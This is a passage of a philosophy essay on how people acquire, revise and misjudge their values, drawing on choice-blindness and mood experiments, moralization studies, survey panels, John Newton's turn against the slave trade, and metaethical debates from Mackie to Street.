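Wentworth and Lorell rely on how people talk about their values, but people can talk fluently about opinions they never held. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. The questionnaire had a hidden slip of paper lightly glued to its first page. When people folded the page over the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and exposed opposite versions of some statements. Someone who had agreed that the government should not be allowed to monitor everybody's email now seemed to have agreed that it should.

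The researchers then asked people to read out and explain some of their answers, including two that the trick had reversed. Of the participants, 69% accepted at least one reversed answer, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had originally said. People noticed reversals more often when their original rating was extreme, but still missed about a third of those. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general noticed no more often than the rest. Psychologists call this failure to notice a reversal "choice blindness".

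If people can explain a view they never expressed, they may also make up "I thought I wanted that" on the spot, without having had any such belief. The results are also a problem for the idea that feelings are evidence of what a person values. Hall and colleagues point out that if people had gut feelings about these issues, the reversed answers should have felt wrong.

But choice blindness also offers Wentworth and Lorell some support. *Depolarizing American voters*, a later experiment with the same method, suggests that people infer their reasons from the answers they appear to have given. They would then be learning about their own attitudes from evidence, though the evidence is a doctored form and not a feeling. What they learn can last, since *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses* found that changes in political preferences were still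 present a week later. Strandberg and colleagues also found that these changes were largest among people who made up reasons for the false answers.

Feelings may still have some influence when people don't notice the trick. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) reports an online version run before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. People failed to correct 55% of 4,848 altered answers, but they were less confident in those answers than in their real ones. Rieznik and colleagues see this as unconscious detection. However, the altered answers always showed a mild opinion, so a simpler explanation may be that people are less confident about mild opinions in general.

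The researchers also told people that their answers put them closer to the candidate they opposed. None of the 56 people interviewed face to face changed their voting intention, and some said their feelings about the other party were too strong. In Sweden, voting intentions did shift. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) found that people there detected at most 22% of altered answers. People seem to rely on a written record when they have no strong feeling that contradicts it.

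### Blaming the weather

Psychologists have tested explaining away most directly with moods. Gerald Clore had worked on a theory that people come to like whoever is present when something good happens to them. Schwarz and Clore (2003) recall in *Mood as Information* that Clore began to wonder why, if this were true, people don't all fall in love with the paymaster. Perhaps a good feeling makes people like someone only if they think the feeling is a response to that person.

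In their first experiment, published in 1983, Norbert Schwarz and Clore put participants in a small, dark, soundproofed room. They told some that the room tended to make people tense and depressed, told others that it made people elated, and told the rest nothing about its effects. Participants then described a happy or sad event from their lives in detail and rated how satisfied they were with life as a whole.

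Describing a sad event lowered participants' satisfaction, but much less when they could blame the room for their mood. Sadness lowered it more when they felt sad in a room that was supposed to cheer them up. Both results match the calculation about ant larvae, in which disgust is no evidence if the inborn aversion was active and stronger evidence if it wasn't. The results are hard to explain if sad moods lower satisfaction only by bringing back sad memories, because everyone in the sad group had just recalled something sad.

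Happy participants did not discount their mood in the same way, though the logic applies equally to them. Schwarz and Clore suggest that people feel more need to explain a bad mood than a good one. If so, people may be slow to question feelings they enjoy, such as a drug rush or the taste of sugar.

In the second, much more famous experiment, an interviewer telephoned students on sunny or rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. The experiment had only 84 respondents, according to Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2015). When the interviewer didn't mention the weather, satisfaction averaged 6.57 out of 10 on sunny days and 4.86 on rainy ones. The difference disappeared when the interviewer first asked, in passing, what the weather was like.

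Much larger studies have found no effect of weather on life satisfaction. In *Rain & Happiness*, Simonsohn (2015) reports that the effect was essentially zero in the about 90,000 Australian observations that Feddersen and colleagues analysed. Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless found no effect among a million Americans. The original difference of 1.7 points is also suspiciously large, since recently married and recently widowed people differ by only about 1.5.

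The studies differ in ways that might matter. Schwarz and Clore picked the first sunny days after a long grey spell, when the weather should affect mood most. But Simonsohn notes that the rainy days produced the difference, and those came after several days of rain. Lucas and Lawless found that unseasonable weather had no larger effect. Schwarz has objected that the 1983 study was about how people misattribute moods, not about weather, and that the later studies did not measure mood. That is a fair defence of the theory, and Simonsohn agrees that the failures don't refute it. But if rain doesn't make people less satisfied, asking about the weather can't remove that effect, so the telephone study is no longer good evidence for the theory.

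The remaining evidence is the experiment in the soundproofed room and weaker evidence from daily life. *Affect and satisfaction time dependency* (2024) found that people's judgments of satisfaction varied with how they felt at the moment, as the theory predicts, but the study was correlational, so it could not rule out other explanations.

These results about moods may not apply to values. Being satisfied with life is different from valuing something, and a mood is easier to misread than an emotion. Schwarz and Clore point out that people are usually angry about something in particular, which makes them less likely to mistake the cause of their anger than the cause of a bad mood. Ruth's nausea also seems to be about something in particular, the bacon. Schwarz and Clore add that even specific emotions stop influencing a judgment when people learn that the emotions are irrelevant to it. Researchers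 could test whether this holds for values by telling some long-term vegetarians that humans may have evolved a disgust at meat. If those who feel sick at the smell of bacon then became less sure that they mind eating pigs, they had been using the feeling as evidence. If they remained just as sure, their conviction probably rested on something else.

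## How do people acquire or abandon deep commitments?

Ruth could say what had changed her mind about bacon, but people often can't say what drew them to a religion, a vocation or an art until they have practiced it for years. Such changes are hard to explain either as beliefs about what is good or as urges shaped by reinforcement. They take too much deliberate effort to look like conditioning, yet they often begin before the person can state the belief that would justify them.

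### Working towards a value

The philosopher Agnes Callard calls the effort to acquire a new value "aspiration". One of her examples, described in a Philosophers' Magazine review of her book on the subject, is a person who takes music appreciation classes and works to stay awake and attentive at symphonies. She doesn't enjoy classical music yet, but she goes because she is trying to become someone who does.

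In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard argues that a student learning to appreciate music acts on a "proleptic", or anticipatory, reason. The student wants whatever other people hear in the music, but she can't yet say what that is. If she only wanted a good grade or to impress her friends, she could stop listening once she had the grade or knew what to say in the interval. But she knows that her appreciation is defective and feels the need to improve it. Her present reason is provisional, something like "there is more in this than I can hear", and she expects to replace it with a better one as she learns.

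If a student doesn't value music until the end of a music course, valuing it must involve more than believing it is good on the word of people who love it. A defender of the belief account can say that she already held that belief, but many people believe opera is good and never go.

A reinforcement theorist can explain how the student might come to like symphonies, since they become familiar and she might promise herself chocolate for staying awake. But she would probably feel she had failed if she came to like them only because they reminded her of chocolate. A Humean could add that she has an ordinary desire to be a music lover all along. Callard distinguishes aspiration from changing one's desires to get something one already wants, as when a smoker takes a drug to reduce the craving for cigarettes. The smoker knows what the drug is for, whereas the student has only a vague idea of what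 she is working towards.

*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a critical review of Callard's book, objects that her characters have only an intellectual respect for their pursuits and no actual desire for them. This is fair, since most people who take up music have already enjoyed some of it. Reinforcement can build on that early pleasure, but the pleasure doesn't explain why a student sits through difficult pieces when she could replay the tunes she likes.

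Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, describes a dilemma for anyone who claims to have created their own values. If the new values are continuous with the old ones, the person hasn't really changed. If they aren't, the old values gave no reason to adopt them, and the change seems merely to have happened. Callard answers that a music student can take direction from the person she is trying to become, and that her present efforts are imperfect attempts at valuing music. Ruth's new values were continuous with her old ones, because she extended to pigs a concern she already had for dogs.

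A student trying to appreciate music can't check in advance that there is anything in it to appreciate. A recruit to a cult may work just as hard at a guru's teachings and feel, like the student, that he is missing something. Callard's account can explain both efforts, but someone has to examine the music and the teachings to find out which effort was worthwhile.

### Choosing to become someone else

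L. A. Paul, another philosopher, is more doubtful that people can reason their way into new values. Paul (2019) imagines that you have the chance to become a vampire. A friend who has done it says you can't know what it is like until you are one. Paul's everyday example is having a first child. Villiger, in *Transformative Experience*, explains that such experiences teach people something they could not learn without them and radically alter their point of view.

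Each change causes its own problem for decision theory. In *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019), Paul says the calculation is missing a value for the new experience. Even someone who could supply it would have to decide whether to judge by their present values or their later ones. Suppose Ruth, who has no children, rates life without a child at 6 and life with one at 4, but would rate them at 3 and 9 if she had a child. Her present values favour staying childless, while her later ones would favour having the child. Paul suggests that people in this position should ask whether they want to discover who they would become.

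This makes "I was wrong" hard to interpret. A mother who once wanted no children may say she was mistaken about what matters. Motherhood could have shown her something valuable, or it could have given her new rewards and so new values. We would expect her to approve of her choice in either case, just as the vampires approve of theirs.

Callard rejects the assumption that such a change starts with a single decision and then unfolds by itself. She argues that people work their way into parenthood. They might look after friends' babies and imagine having a family, and they go on learning for years after the birth. I think Callard's account and the one she rejects are each right about some cases. The music student can come to value music gradually, and can leave a concert at the interval. But a person can't become a vampire temporarily, and someone who becomes a parent by accident may have had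 no wish to learn.

### Putting a value into words

If people start with only a vague sense of what matters to them, finding words for it may be part of acquiring the value. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor developed this idea along with his concept of "strong evaluation", which *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* traces to a 1976 paper. *Strong evaluations* contrasts it with the preferences of a "simple weigher", who compares desires without much reflection. A strong evaluator also judges the desires themselves, for example as generous or petty. Taylor argued that the words people choose for these judgments partly shape what they describe.

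A man might feel uneasy whenever someone praises his younger colleague because he is envious, but tell himself that he cares about standards. Having said so, he might begin to check everyone's work, including his own, and ten years later really care about standards. His description was false at first, but giving it helped make it true, whereas describing someone's blood pressure does not change it.

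Taylor holds that a description can still be wrong, because it has to be faithful to a feeling that existed before the words. This partly supports the belief account, since a person can misdescribe what they care about. But if believing a description changes what a person cares about, the belief is poor evidence of what they cared about before. Even if the man's description fits him after ten years, it may not have been accurate at the start. The choice-blindness experiments, in which people defended opinions they had never expressed, illustrate this problem. A reinforcement theorist can explain the same effect without assuming that people discover anything about themselves, because a new description changes which thoughts and feelings come to mind together.

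### When eating meat becomes a moral issue

*Understanding the Process of Moralization* (Feinberg, Kovacheff and colleagues, 2019) describes three studies that followed people as something they had considered morally neutral became a moral issue for them. In the first, students took a psychology course whose professor often discussed animal suffering. In the other two, American meat eaters watched videos about animal suffering in three sessions over roughly a month, and answered questions before, between and after the sessions.

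Feinberg and colleagues found that people were most likely to come to see eating meat as a moral issue if they felt guilt, disgust or similar emotions at the thought of it, or if they connected eating meat with moral principles they already held (moral piggybacking). Believing that animals suffer also predicted the change, but in their third study it did not do so independently of these emotions and moral piggybacking. People who found meat tastier were less likely to change their view.

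Emotion and principle each predicted the change independently, so each account seems to have something to explain. But the measures don't separate the accounts cleanly, because guilt usually includes the thought that one has done wrong. A 2017 experiment that Feinberg and colleagues describe is more helpful. Daniel Wisneski and Linda Skitka found that disgusting pictures related to abortion made people see abortion in more moral terms, while unrelated disgusting pictures did not. The disgust apparently had to be about the issue, which simple conditioning would not require.

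Of the 239 people in the second study, 57 came to see eating meat as more of a moral issue, 46 hardly changed, and 136 came to see it as slightly less of one. Feinberg and colleagues suggest that the last group resented the pressure, but that group's average fell by only 0.05 points from one questionnaire to the next, while the first group's rose by 0.41. Everyone watched the videos, so there was no comparison group to show how much people's answers would have changed without them.

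Among those who moralised, the average rose steadily, and Feinberg and colleagues conclude that the process is gradual. Individuals may still change suddenly, because the average would also rise step by step if one participant changed her mind after the first video and another after the third.

Coming to see eating meat as wrong also doesn't seem to spoil its taste. Rozin and colleagues found that moral vegetarians were more disgusted by meat than health vegetarians were, but the two groups liked it about equally. The researchers had expected the moral group to like it less.

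### What surveys find over decades

A month is a short time in the life of a commitment. Sociologists who study longer periods often start from one of two models, which Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, write as equations:

active updating: answer now = previous answer + new influences

settled dispositions: answer now = fixed tendency + passing influences

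Kiley and Vaisey tested two models of how people's attitudes and behaviour change. Suppose a survey regularly asks Ruth whether working mothers can be as close to their children as other mothers, and one year she agrees more strongly because she has just met an impressive working mother. If she is an active updater, that answer becomes her new starting point, but if her disposition is settled, she drifts back to her old answer. On 183 questions from American surveys between 2006 and 2014, most changes did not last. Lasting changes were somewhat more common among younger people. They were also somewhat more common for public behaviour and high-profile issues than for private attitudes.

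Dutch data on values show a similar pattern. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 people through seven surveys over 12 years. For a typical value, people's rankings relative to one another correlated at 0.53 from one survey to the next and at 0.44 from the first to the last. If people had answered without error and each answer had depended only on the one before, the correlation between the first and last surveys would have fallen to about 0.53⁶, or 0.02. Much of the change between surveys must therefore have been temporary or due to imprecise answers.

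People's values changed most when they were young. The youngest Dutch generation, whose average age was 21 at the start, came to care more about security and the welfare of others, and less about excitement and social recognition. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) analysed two German surveys lasting 18 and 26 years. In the longer one, values changed mainly between the mid-twenties and the mid-thirties. "Conservation" values, which concern security and tradition, rose during those years. But that survey measured them by asking how important it was to have children and a happy partnership, so the rise may reflect people starting families more than a wider turn towards tradition.

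The causes of change in people's values are less clear. Pop and David (2026), in *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?*, combined 35 studies and found a small average change of about 0.33 standard deviations. War and terrorism had the largest effect, 0.94 on conservation values, but that figure comes from only three samples. The passage of time alone was associated with changes of 0.28 to 0.46, at least as large as those associated with emigration and about as large as those associated with education. Some effects also fade. *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese* cites a study in which Finnish adolescents valued security more after the attacks of 11 September 2001, then soon returned to their earlier level. However, *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points to growing evidence from longer surveys that major life transitions do change attitudes and values.

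Stability alone favours neither account, since either early rewards or a continuing belief could make a value last. The Finnish adolescents may have stopped feeling afraid, or stopped believing they were in danger. The values surveyed are also very general, such as being helpful or forgiving, and someone can rate these highly all their life while changing their mind about whom they should help.

### John Newton and the slave trade

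John Newton, the English clergyman who wrote "Amazing Grace", dated the start of his religious conversion to a storm at sea in March 1748. He sailed as mate of a slave ship later that year and commanded three slave-trading voyages between 1750 and 1754. He left the sea because of a seizure, not because of his conscience. In his memoir, *An Authentic Narrative* (1764), he recalled that the chains and shackles had sometimes shocked him and that he had prayed for a more humane occupation. But he had never doubted that the trade was lawful. He did not condemn it publicly until 1788, when he called it "a business at which my heart now shudders" in *Thoughts upon the African Slave Trade*.

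The two accounts pick out different changes at different dates.

| Date | On the belief account | On the reinforcement account |
|---|---|---|
| 1748: the storm | He forms new beliefs about God, but none about slavery | Terror and relief make prayer valuable to him |
| 1750–54: captain | He thinks the trade lawful, though unpleasant | Pay and respectability outweigh his distress |
| 1754: leaves the sea | None of his values changes | The trade stops rewarding him |
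| By 1788: condemns it | He has concluded that the trade is wrong | Guilt and his friends' approval have turned him against it |

Newton can't have needed new facts about slave ships, because he knew them better than almost any of his readers. A defender of the belief account has to say that Newton finally connected those facts with principles he had held for decades, much as some of Feinberg and colleagues' participants did with meat. Newton blamed inattention and self-interest for hiding the evil. A reinforcement theorist would look for a cause like self-interest, but Newton stopped earning his living from the trade in 1754 and didn't speak out for more than thirty years.

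Approval fits the timing better. By the late 1780s a national campaign had begun, and its leader in Parliament, William Wilberforce, was Newton's friend. But the campaign brought arguments as well as approval, so the timing doesn't show which account is right. Newton could also have reached his opinion years before he published the pamphlet.

Newton's wording changed too, as Taylor would expect. In his ship's journal for 1752, he noted that he had put some boys "slightly in the thumbscrews" to make them confess to a planned revolt. In 1788 he described thumbscrews as causing unbearable pain. In the memoir he had compared himself to a jailer, which made his unease look like distaste for a lawful but disagreeable job. Finding other words may have been part of coming to see the captives as victims of a crime.

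Callard could describe Newton as aspiring to a Christian life before he understood what it required. He said himself that he was not a full believer until long after the storm. Callard's account fits his faith better than his opinion of the slave trade, because the only sign that he sensed something missing in how he treated the captives is his prayer for a more humane occupation.

That prayer shows that Newton had the feeling decades before he publicly judged the slave trade wrong. Huckleberry Finn also had sympathy without a principle to support it, and it was enough to make him lie for Jim, whereas Newton's was not enough to keep him ashore. Newton wrote in 1788 that he had long found the trade disagreeable, but would have left it sooner if he had thought it wrong.

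## If a value can be mistaken, what is it mistaken about?

By 1788 John Newton thought he had been wrong about the slave trade for most of his life. If values are beliefs, he had given up a false one, but it isn't obvious what it was wrong about, since he had long known what happened on slave ships. Some philosophers think such beliefs are about facts of value that hold whatever anyone feels. Others think they are about what people would want if they knew more, and still others think there is nothing for them to be right about.

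### Facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes

The strictest moral realists hold that the slave trade was wrong in 1750 and would have been wrong even if everyone, including the captives, had approved of it. On this view, Newton's "I was wrong" means that he was mistaken about a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, much as he could have been mistaken about the position of a reef.

This view separates being mistaken from being irrational. Parfit (2001) imagines someone who falsely believes that their hotel is on fire. It may be rational for them to jump into the canal, though they have no reason to, because reasons come from the facts while rationality depends on what a person believes. Similarly, Newton may have been rational to make another voyage while he believed the trade was lawful, even though he had strong reason to stay ashore. People who revise a value often say that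 they had missed something rather than that they had reasoned badly.

J. L. Mackie agreed that moral claims are meant to describe facts of this kind, but argued in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) that there are none. Such facts would have to be unlike anything else in the world, because knowing one would give a person a reason to act, whatever that person wanted. He concluded that ordinary moral claims are false.

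This view has odd consequences for revision. Because nothing matters in the required sense, "I was wrong to think that mattered" is always true and "Now I see what does matter" is always false. A man who stops believing that his career matters has corrected a mistake, but he makes another if he decides that his children are what really matters. If Newton thought in 1752 only that nothing made the slave trade wrong, he was right then, and he was mistaken by 1788, when he thought it was wrong. Mackie could still prefer the later Newton and campaign beside him, but could not say that Newton had discovered that the trade was wrong.

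### What a better-informed self would want

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, looks for facts about value among ordinary natural facts. Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country, feels miserable and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie with complete knowledge of himself and his surroundings and no faults in his reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie and milk is not.

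The relevant preference is what Lonnie-Plus would want *for Lonnie*, because the two have different needs. Lonnie could use more information, for example, which Lonnie-Plus already has. The facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances, rather than Lonnie-Plus's opinion, make the fluids good for Lonnie, and those facts also explain the opinion. Lonnie can therefore be wrong to want milk. His mistake is about a real fact, though one that depends on what he is like.

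This account covers only what is good for a particular person. A fully informed Newton might still have wanted the young Newton to accept a well-paid command. Railton gives a separate account of moral rightness, which is roughly what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally. The slave trade fails that test because the captives' interests count. But Railton accepts that people can know such a fact and not care. In his discussion, Hume's "sensible knave", who cheats whenever it benefits him, can agree that his attitude is unjust and ask why that should matter to him, without misunderstanding the word "unjust". Moral beliefs can therefore be wrong on Railton's theory, but they don't motivate people by themselves.

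A year after publishing his proof against matching desires to beliefs about the good, David Lewis tied value more closely to motivation. In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), he proposed that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. For Lewis, valuing something means wanting to want it, and ideal conditions include imagining it as fully and vividly as possible. On this view, Newton's acceptance of the trade was mistaken if fully imagining a captive's life would have turned him against it.

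Lewis's definition doesn't specify who "we" are. If people would respond differently even under ideal conditions, some things will be values for some people but not for others. Lewis conceded that if the word "value" strictly requires more than this, Mackie was right. Smith (1989) defended a related theory of what makes actions right, and later argued that when we talk about reasons, we assume that all fully rational people would end up with the same desires. If they would not, Smith's theory also leads to Mackie's conclusion.

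The table compares Lewis's theory with the views of the strict realist and Mackie.

| What a value has to match | "I was wrong to care about that" means | Could someone with full information and imagination still be wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts independent of attitudes | It was never worth caring about | Yes |
| What we would value under ideal conditions | I would not have valued it if I had imagined it fully | No |
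| Nothing | It did not matter, and nor does anything else | Yes, if they thought that anything mattered |

### Inaccurate desires

All these theories concern beliefs about value, but Allan Hazlett argues that desires themselves can be accurate or inaccurate. According to WashU's summary of his 2024 book, *The Epistemology of Desire and the Problem of Nihilism*, he follows Anscombe in holding that goodness is to desire what truth is to belief. Ruth's craving would then be inaccurate if eating bacon isn't good, whatever she believes about it.

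Hazlett argues in *Desire That Amounts to Knowledge* that a desire can even amount to knowledge, because someone can know that a thing is good by desiring it, without believing that it is good. Huckleberry Finn seems to be an example. He wanted Jim to be safe, which was good, and his weeks with Jim had given him a sound basis for wanting it. If Hazlett is right, the fact that values can be mistaken doesn't show that they are beliefs, because desires could be mistaken too.

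Desires that favour particular people are a problem for this view. Suppose two mothers each want their own daughter to win the only scholarship. The two outcomes can't each be better than the other, all things considered. Hazlett (2018), in *The guise of the good and the problem of partiality*, proposes that such special concern is a kind of illusion. This is consistent, but it implies that much of family life and friendship involves error. Alex Gregory's view that desires are beliefs about reasons has an advantage here, because each mother can have a reason to favour her own daughter.

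In a 2026 review, Gregory explains the problem of nihilism that the title of Hazlett's book refers to. If nothing were good, all desires would seem to be irrational, yet it also seems that wanting some things would still be all right. Humeans can say that desires are never irrational, but Hazlett can't. He answers that wanting something you believe isn't good need not be irrational. This would excuse Ruth's craving, but it makes it harder to explain why she should try to bring her desires into line with her judgment.

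Steven Byrnes gives a more practical answer to nihilism in *Valence & Normativity*. He argues that wanting justice for the oppressed and wanting to sit down after standing too long are both products of valence, so even if there were no moral truth, that would be no reason to sit down instead of seeking justice.

Hunter (2026), in *Sortal Quality*, doubts that anything is simply good, but is certain that there are good umbrellas and dreadful football players. On his view, desire aims at things that are good of their sort. That explains many everyday mistakes, such as wanting an umbrella that turns out to leak. But Newton's ship may have been an excellent slave ship, so to explain what was wrong with caring about it, Hunter needs the standard for a good person, which he treats as a special case of the same kind of goodness.

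### Doubting an attitude

Simon Blackburn tries to make sense of mistaken values without any such facts. As an expressivist, he thinks that "stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval of stealing rather than describing it. Bex-Priestley (2018), in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, explains how Blackburn can still talk about truth. On this view, saying it is *true* that stealing is wrong just expresses the same disapproval again, and calling someone's opinion mistaken is a way of rejecting it. Ruth can say that she was mistaken at twenty, because she now disapproves of what she accepted then.

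Blackburn has a harder time explaining what someone means by "I may be mistaken now". Someone who doubts their belief that grass is green thinks it may not match the grass, but disapproval doesn't have to match anything. Blackburn's answer, in *Ruling Passions* (1998), starts from qualities he admires, such as information, sensitivity, imagination and coherence. He sees that other people form bad opinions because they lack these qualities, and he can't assume that he is any different. On this account, to think that I may be wrong is to think that I might drop the attitude if I improved in these ways.

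Bex-Priestley pictures a hall of possible observers, arranged by how well informed and how sensitive they are. Ruth most admires an observer called Irene, so she doubts her own opinion of bacon if she thinks Irene might not share it. Irene may in turn see room for improvement in herself and admire Jon. The series might end with Edna, who sees no way to improve.

In 2007 Andy Egan argued that this account gives each person an unearned privilege. A value counts as stable here if it would survive every change its holder would regard as an improvement. Applied to Ruth, Egan's argument runs as follows.

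1. Other people can have stable values that are mistaken. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a perfectly coherent Caligula who aims only to make others suffer. Nothing that he would call an improvement would change his mind, and he is still wrong.
2. For one of Ruth's own values to be mistaken, on Blackburn's account, some improvement would have to lead her to drop it.
3. If the value is stable, no improvement would lead her to drop it. So none of her values can be both stable and mistaken.
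4. Ruth therefore knows, before looking at any evidence, that she is safe from a kind of error that can trap other people.

Blackburn had said it would be "unpardonably smug" to exempt oneself from the defects one sees in others, and this looks like such an exemption.

In *Truth and a Priori Possibility* (2009), Blackburn replied that Egan had conflated two claims. Blackburn accepts that a value is true if no real improvement would undermine it, but not that it is true if nothing the person could *recognise* as an improvement would undermine it. Ruth could be too insensitive to see which changes would make her better, and so be unable to correct a mistaken value.

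Sebastian Köhler objected in 2015 that this doesn't explain what state of mind Ruth is in when she thinks she may be stuck. For an expressivist, calling a change a real improvement expresses approval of it, and the changes Ruth approves of are the ones she considers improvements. To think she may be stuck, she would have to believe both that her value would survive all of those changes and that it might not survive some of them.

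Michael Ridge answered in the same year that people often have such thoughts. Ruth can believe that the sun will rise tomorrow and still admit a small chance that it won't. If she is 95% sure that her opposition to torture is stable, she can think it may be mistaken, because she sees a 5% chance that some improvement would lead her to give it up. She contradicts herself in thinking this only if she is completely certain that her opposition is stable, and anyone that certain is already smug, whether or not they are an expressivist.

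Bex-Priestley thinks Ridge's reply fails, because Ruth can ask what would follow if her opposition to torture were stable. As an expressivist, she has to answer that it would then be true, whereas a realist can say that it might still be false. Bex-Priestley accepts the difference but thinks it does little harm. Ruth can doubt any of her values and think that many people are better judges than she is, but she can't believe that one of her mistakes is beyond all correction. Lenman (2014), in *Gibbardian Humility*, likewise argues that an expressivist can show as much humility in moral conversations as they expect from others.

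The privilege is still odd, because Caligula could use the same reasoning to conclude that he is safe from incurable error. Bex-Priestley replies that Ruth has access to the truth because she has the qualities of a decent inquirer, not because she is Ruth. But Caligula would say the same about the qualities he admires. *Quasi-realism and Relativism*, a review of Blackburn's work, raises a similar worry by suggesting that different attitudes would produce different ethics with equal claims to truth. Blackburn can answer that calling the claims equal is itself a moral judgment, and one he rejects.

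But Egan's objection concerns mistakes that nobody could correct from within their own outlook. Newton and Ruth both corrected theirs. Blackburn's account can explain both cases, so a reinforcement theorist could adopt it. Ruth's concern for pigs could be an attitude that guilt and approval produced, and she could still say "I was wrong" and mean it.

### Do the origins of values discredit them?

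In 2006 the philosopher Sharon Street argued that natural selection creates a dilemma for realists, who think facts about value don't depend on our attitudes. Ancestors who cared for their children and returned favours left more descendants, which is probably why most people think these things good. If selection had no connection with the facts about value, our values would match them only by a remarkable coincidence. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. A realist could say instead that selection favoured people who grasped the facts. Street answers that there is a simpler explanation, since caring for children leaves more surviving children whether or not it is good.

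Street concludes that value depends on attitudes. On her view, a value can still be mistaken if it conflicts with what follows from the person's other values together with the ordinary facts.

The argument seems to apply to reinforcement within a lifetime too. Ruth's breakfasts would have tasted just as good whether or not it was wrong to eat pigs, and Newton's employers would have paid him whether or not the trade was wrong. Byrnes traces all valence, directly or indirectly, to innate drives. If there is a true morality independent of those drives and of the ideas people grow up with, he sees no obvious reason why moral reflection should lead to it, other than by luck.

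However, learning during a lifetime differs from natural selection in a way that helps some realists. Selection depends on how many descendants people leave, but a person also learns from how things go for themselves and for others. *Moral Realism* requires facts about value to exist whatever anyone thinks of them and to affect people's thoughts and actions. Lonnie's dehydration does both. If he happens to drink clear fluids and feels better, he may come to want them, in which case reinforcement will have brought his wants closer to what is good for him. Similarly, if cruelty is wrong because of what it does to its victims, a child who learns not to be cruel by seeing a victim cry is responding to what makes cruelty wrong.

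On this view, how a person came to hold a value can be a reason to trust or doubt it. Newton's pay didn't depend on how the captives fared, so his comfort with the trade was no evidence that the trade was acceptable. His occasional shock at the chains was better evidence, because the captives' suffering caused it. A reinforcement theorist who accepts Railton's facts can therefore explain why some learned values deserve more trust than others.

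Strict realists can't give this answer if they think that facts about value cause nothing. David Enoch proposed another in 2010, which assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection pushed people towards valuing what helps them survive, so their values tend to match the facts about value even though those facts didn't cause them. A realist could make a similar argument about learning within a lifetime by starting from the claim that pain is bad, since punishment teaches people to avoid what hurts.

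Street objects that this answer assumes some of the values in question. Realists can reply that we also have to use our eyes to check our eyesight. That is a fair reply to someone who demands a proof that assumes no values, but the same reasoning would let a slaveholder defend his values. He could assume that obedience to one's superiors is good, point out that his upbringing rewarded respect for obedience, and conclude that it had made him a reliable judge of what is good.

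Realists also argue that reasoning can free people from the influences that shaped them. People can work out advanced mathematics, for example, even though selection did not favour those who understood it. Street answers that people judge each value they examine by their other values, which have the same kind of history. Bex-Priestley notes that Street also turned her argument against expressivists in 2011, but thinks they can reply that an expressivist can't coherently regard herself as a hopeless judge of value.

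### Does reflection have one end point?

Lewis, Smith and Blackburn all explain mistaken values in terms of what people would value after some kind of improvement. If Byrnes is right that moral reflection may have no fixed end point, there may be no single answer to what even one person would then value. Different people are even less likely to agree, because moral questions often involve conflicts between drives such as compassion and revenge, and the balance between these drives varies from person to person.

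These theories can allow for some of this. Railton accepts that a fully informed self might find several sets of wants equally good, which would give a person more than one best life. Bex-Priestley considers what happens if Ruth's series of ever better observers never reaches an Edna. If all the observers from some point on agree about something, what they agree on is the truth about it. If the series goes in a circle, the truth is whatever everyone in the circle agrees on.

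Suppose Ruth's reflection could go two ways. If she starts from her horror at suffering, she ends up eating neither bacon nor eggs. If she starts from respect for her family's traditions, she ends up eating eggs from well-kept hens, but still no bacon. If these are the only two outcomes, then at twenty she was wrong about bacon either way. But whether she was also wrong about eggs has no answer, unless there are facts about value that don't depend on where her reflection leads.
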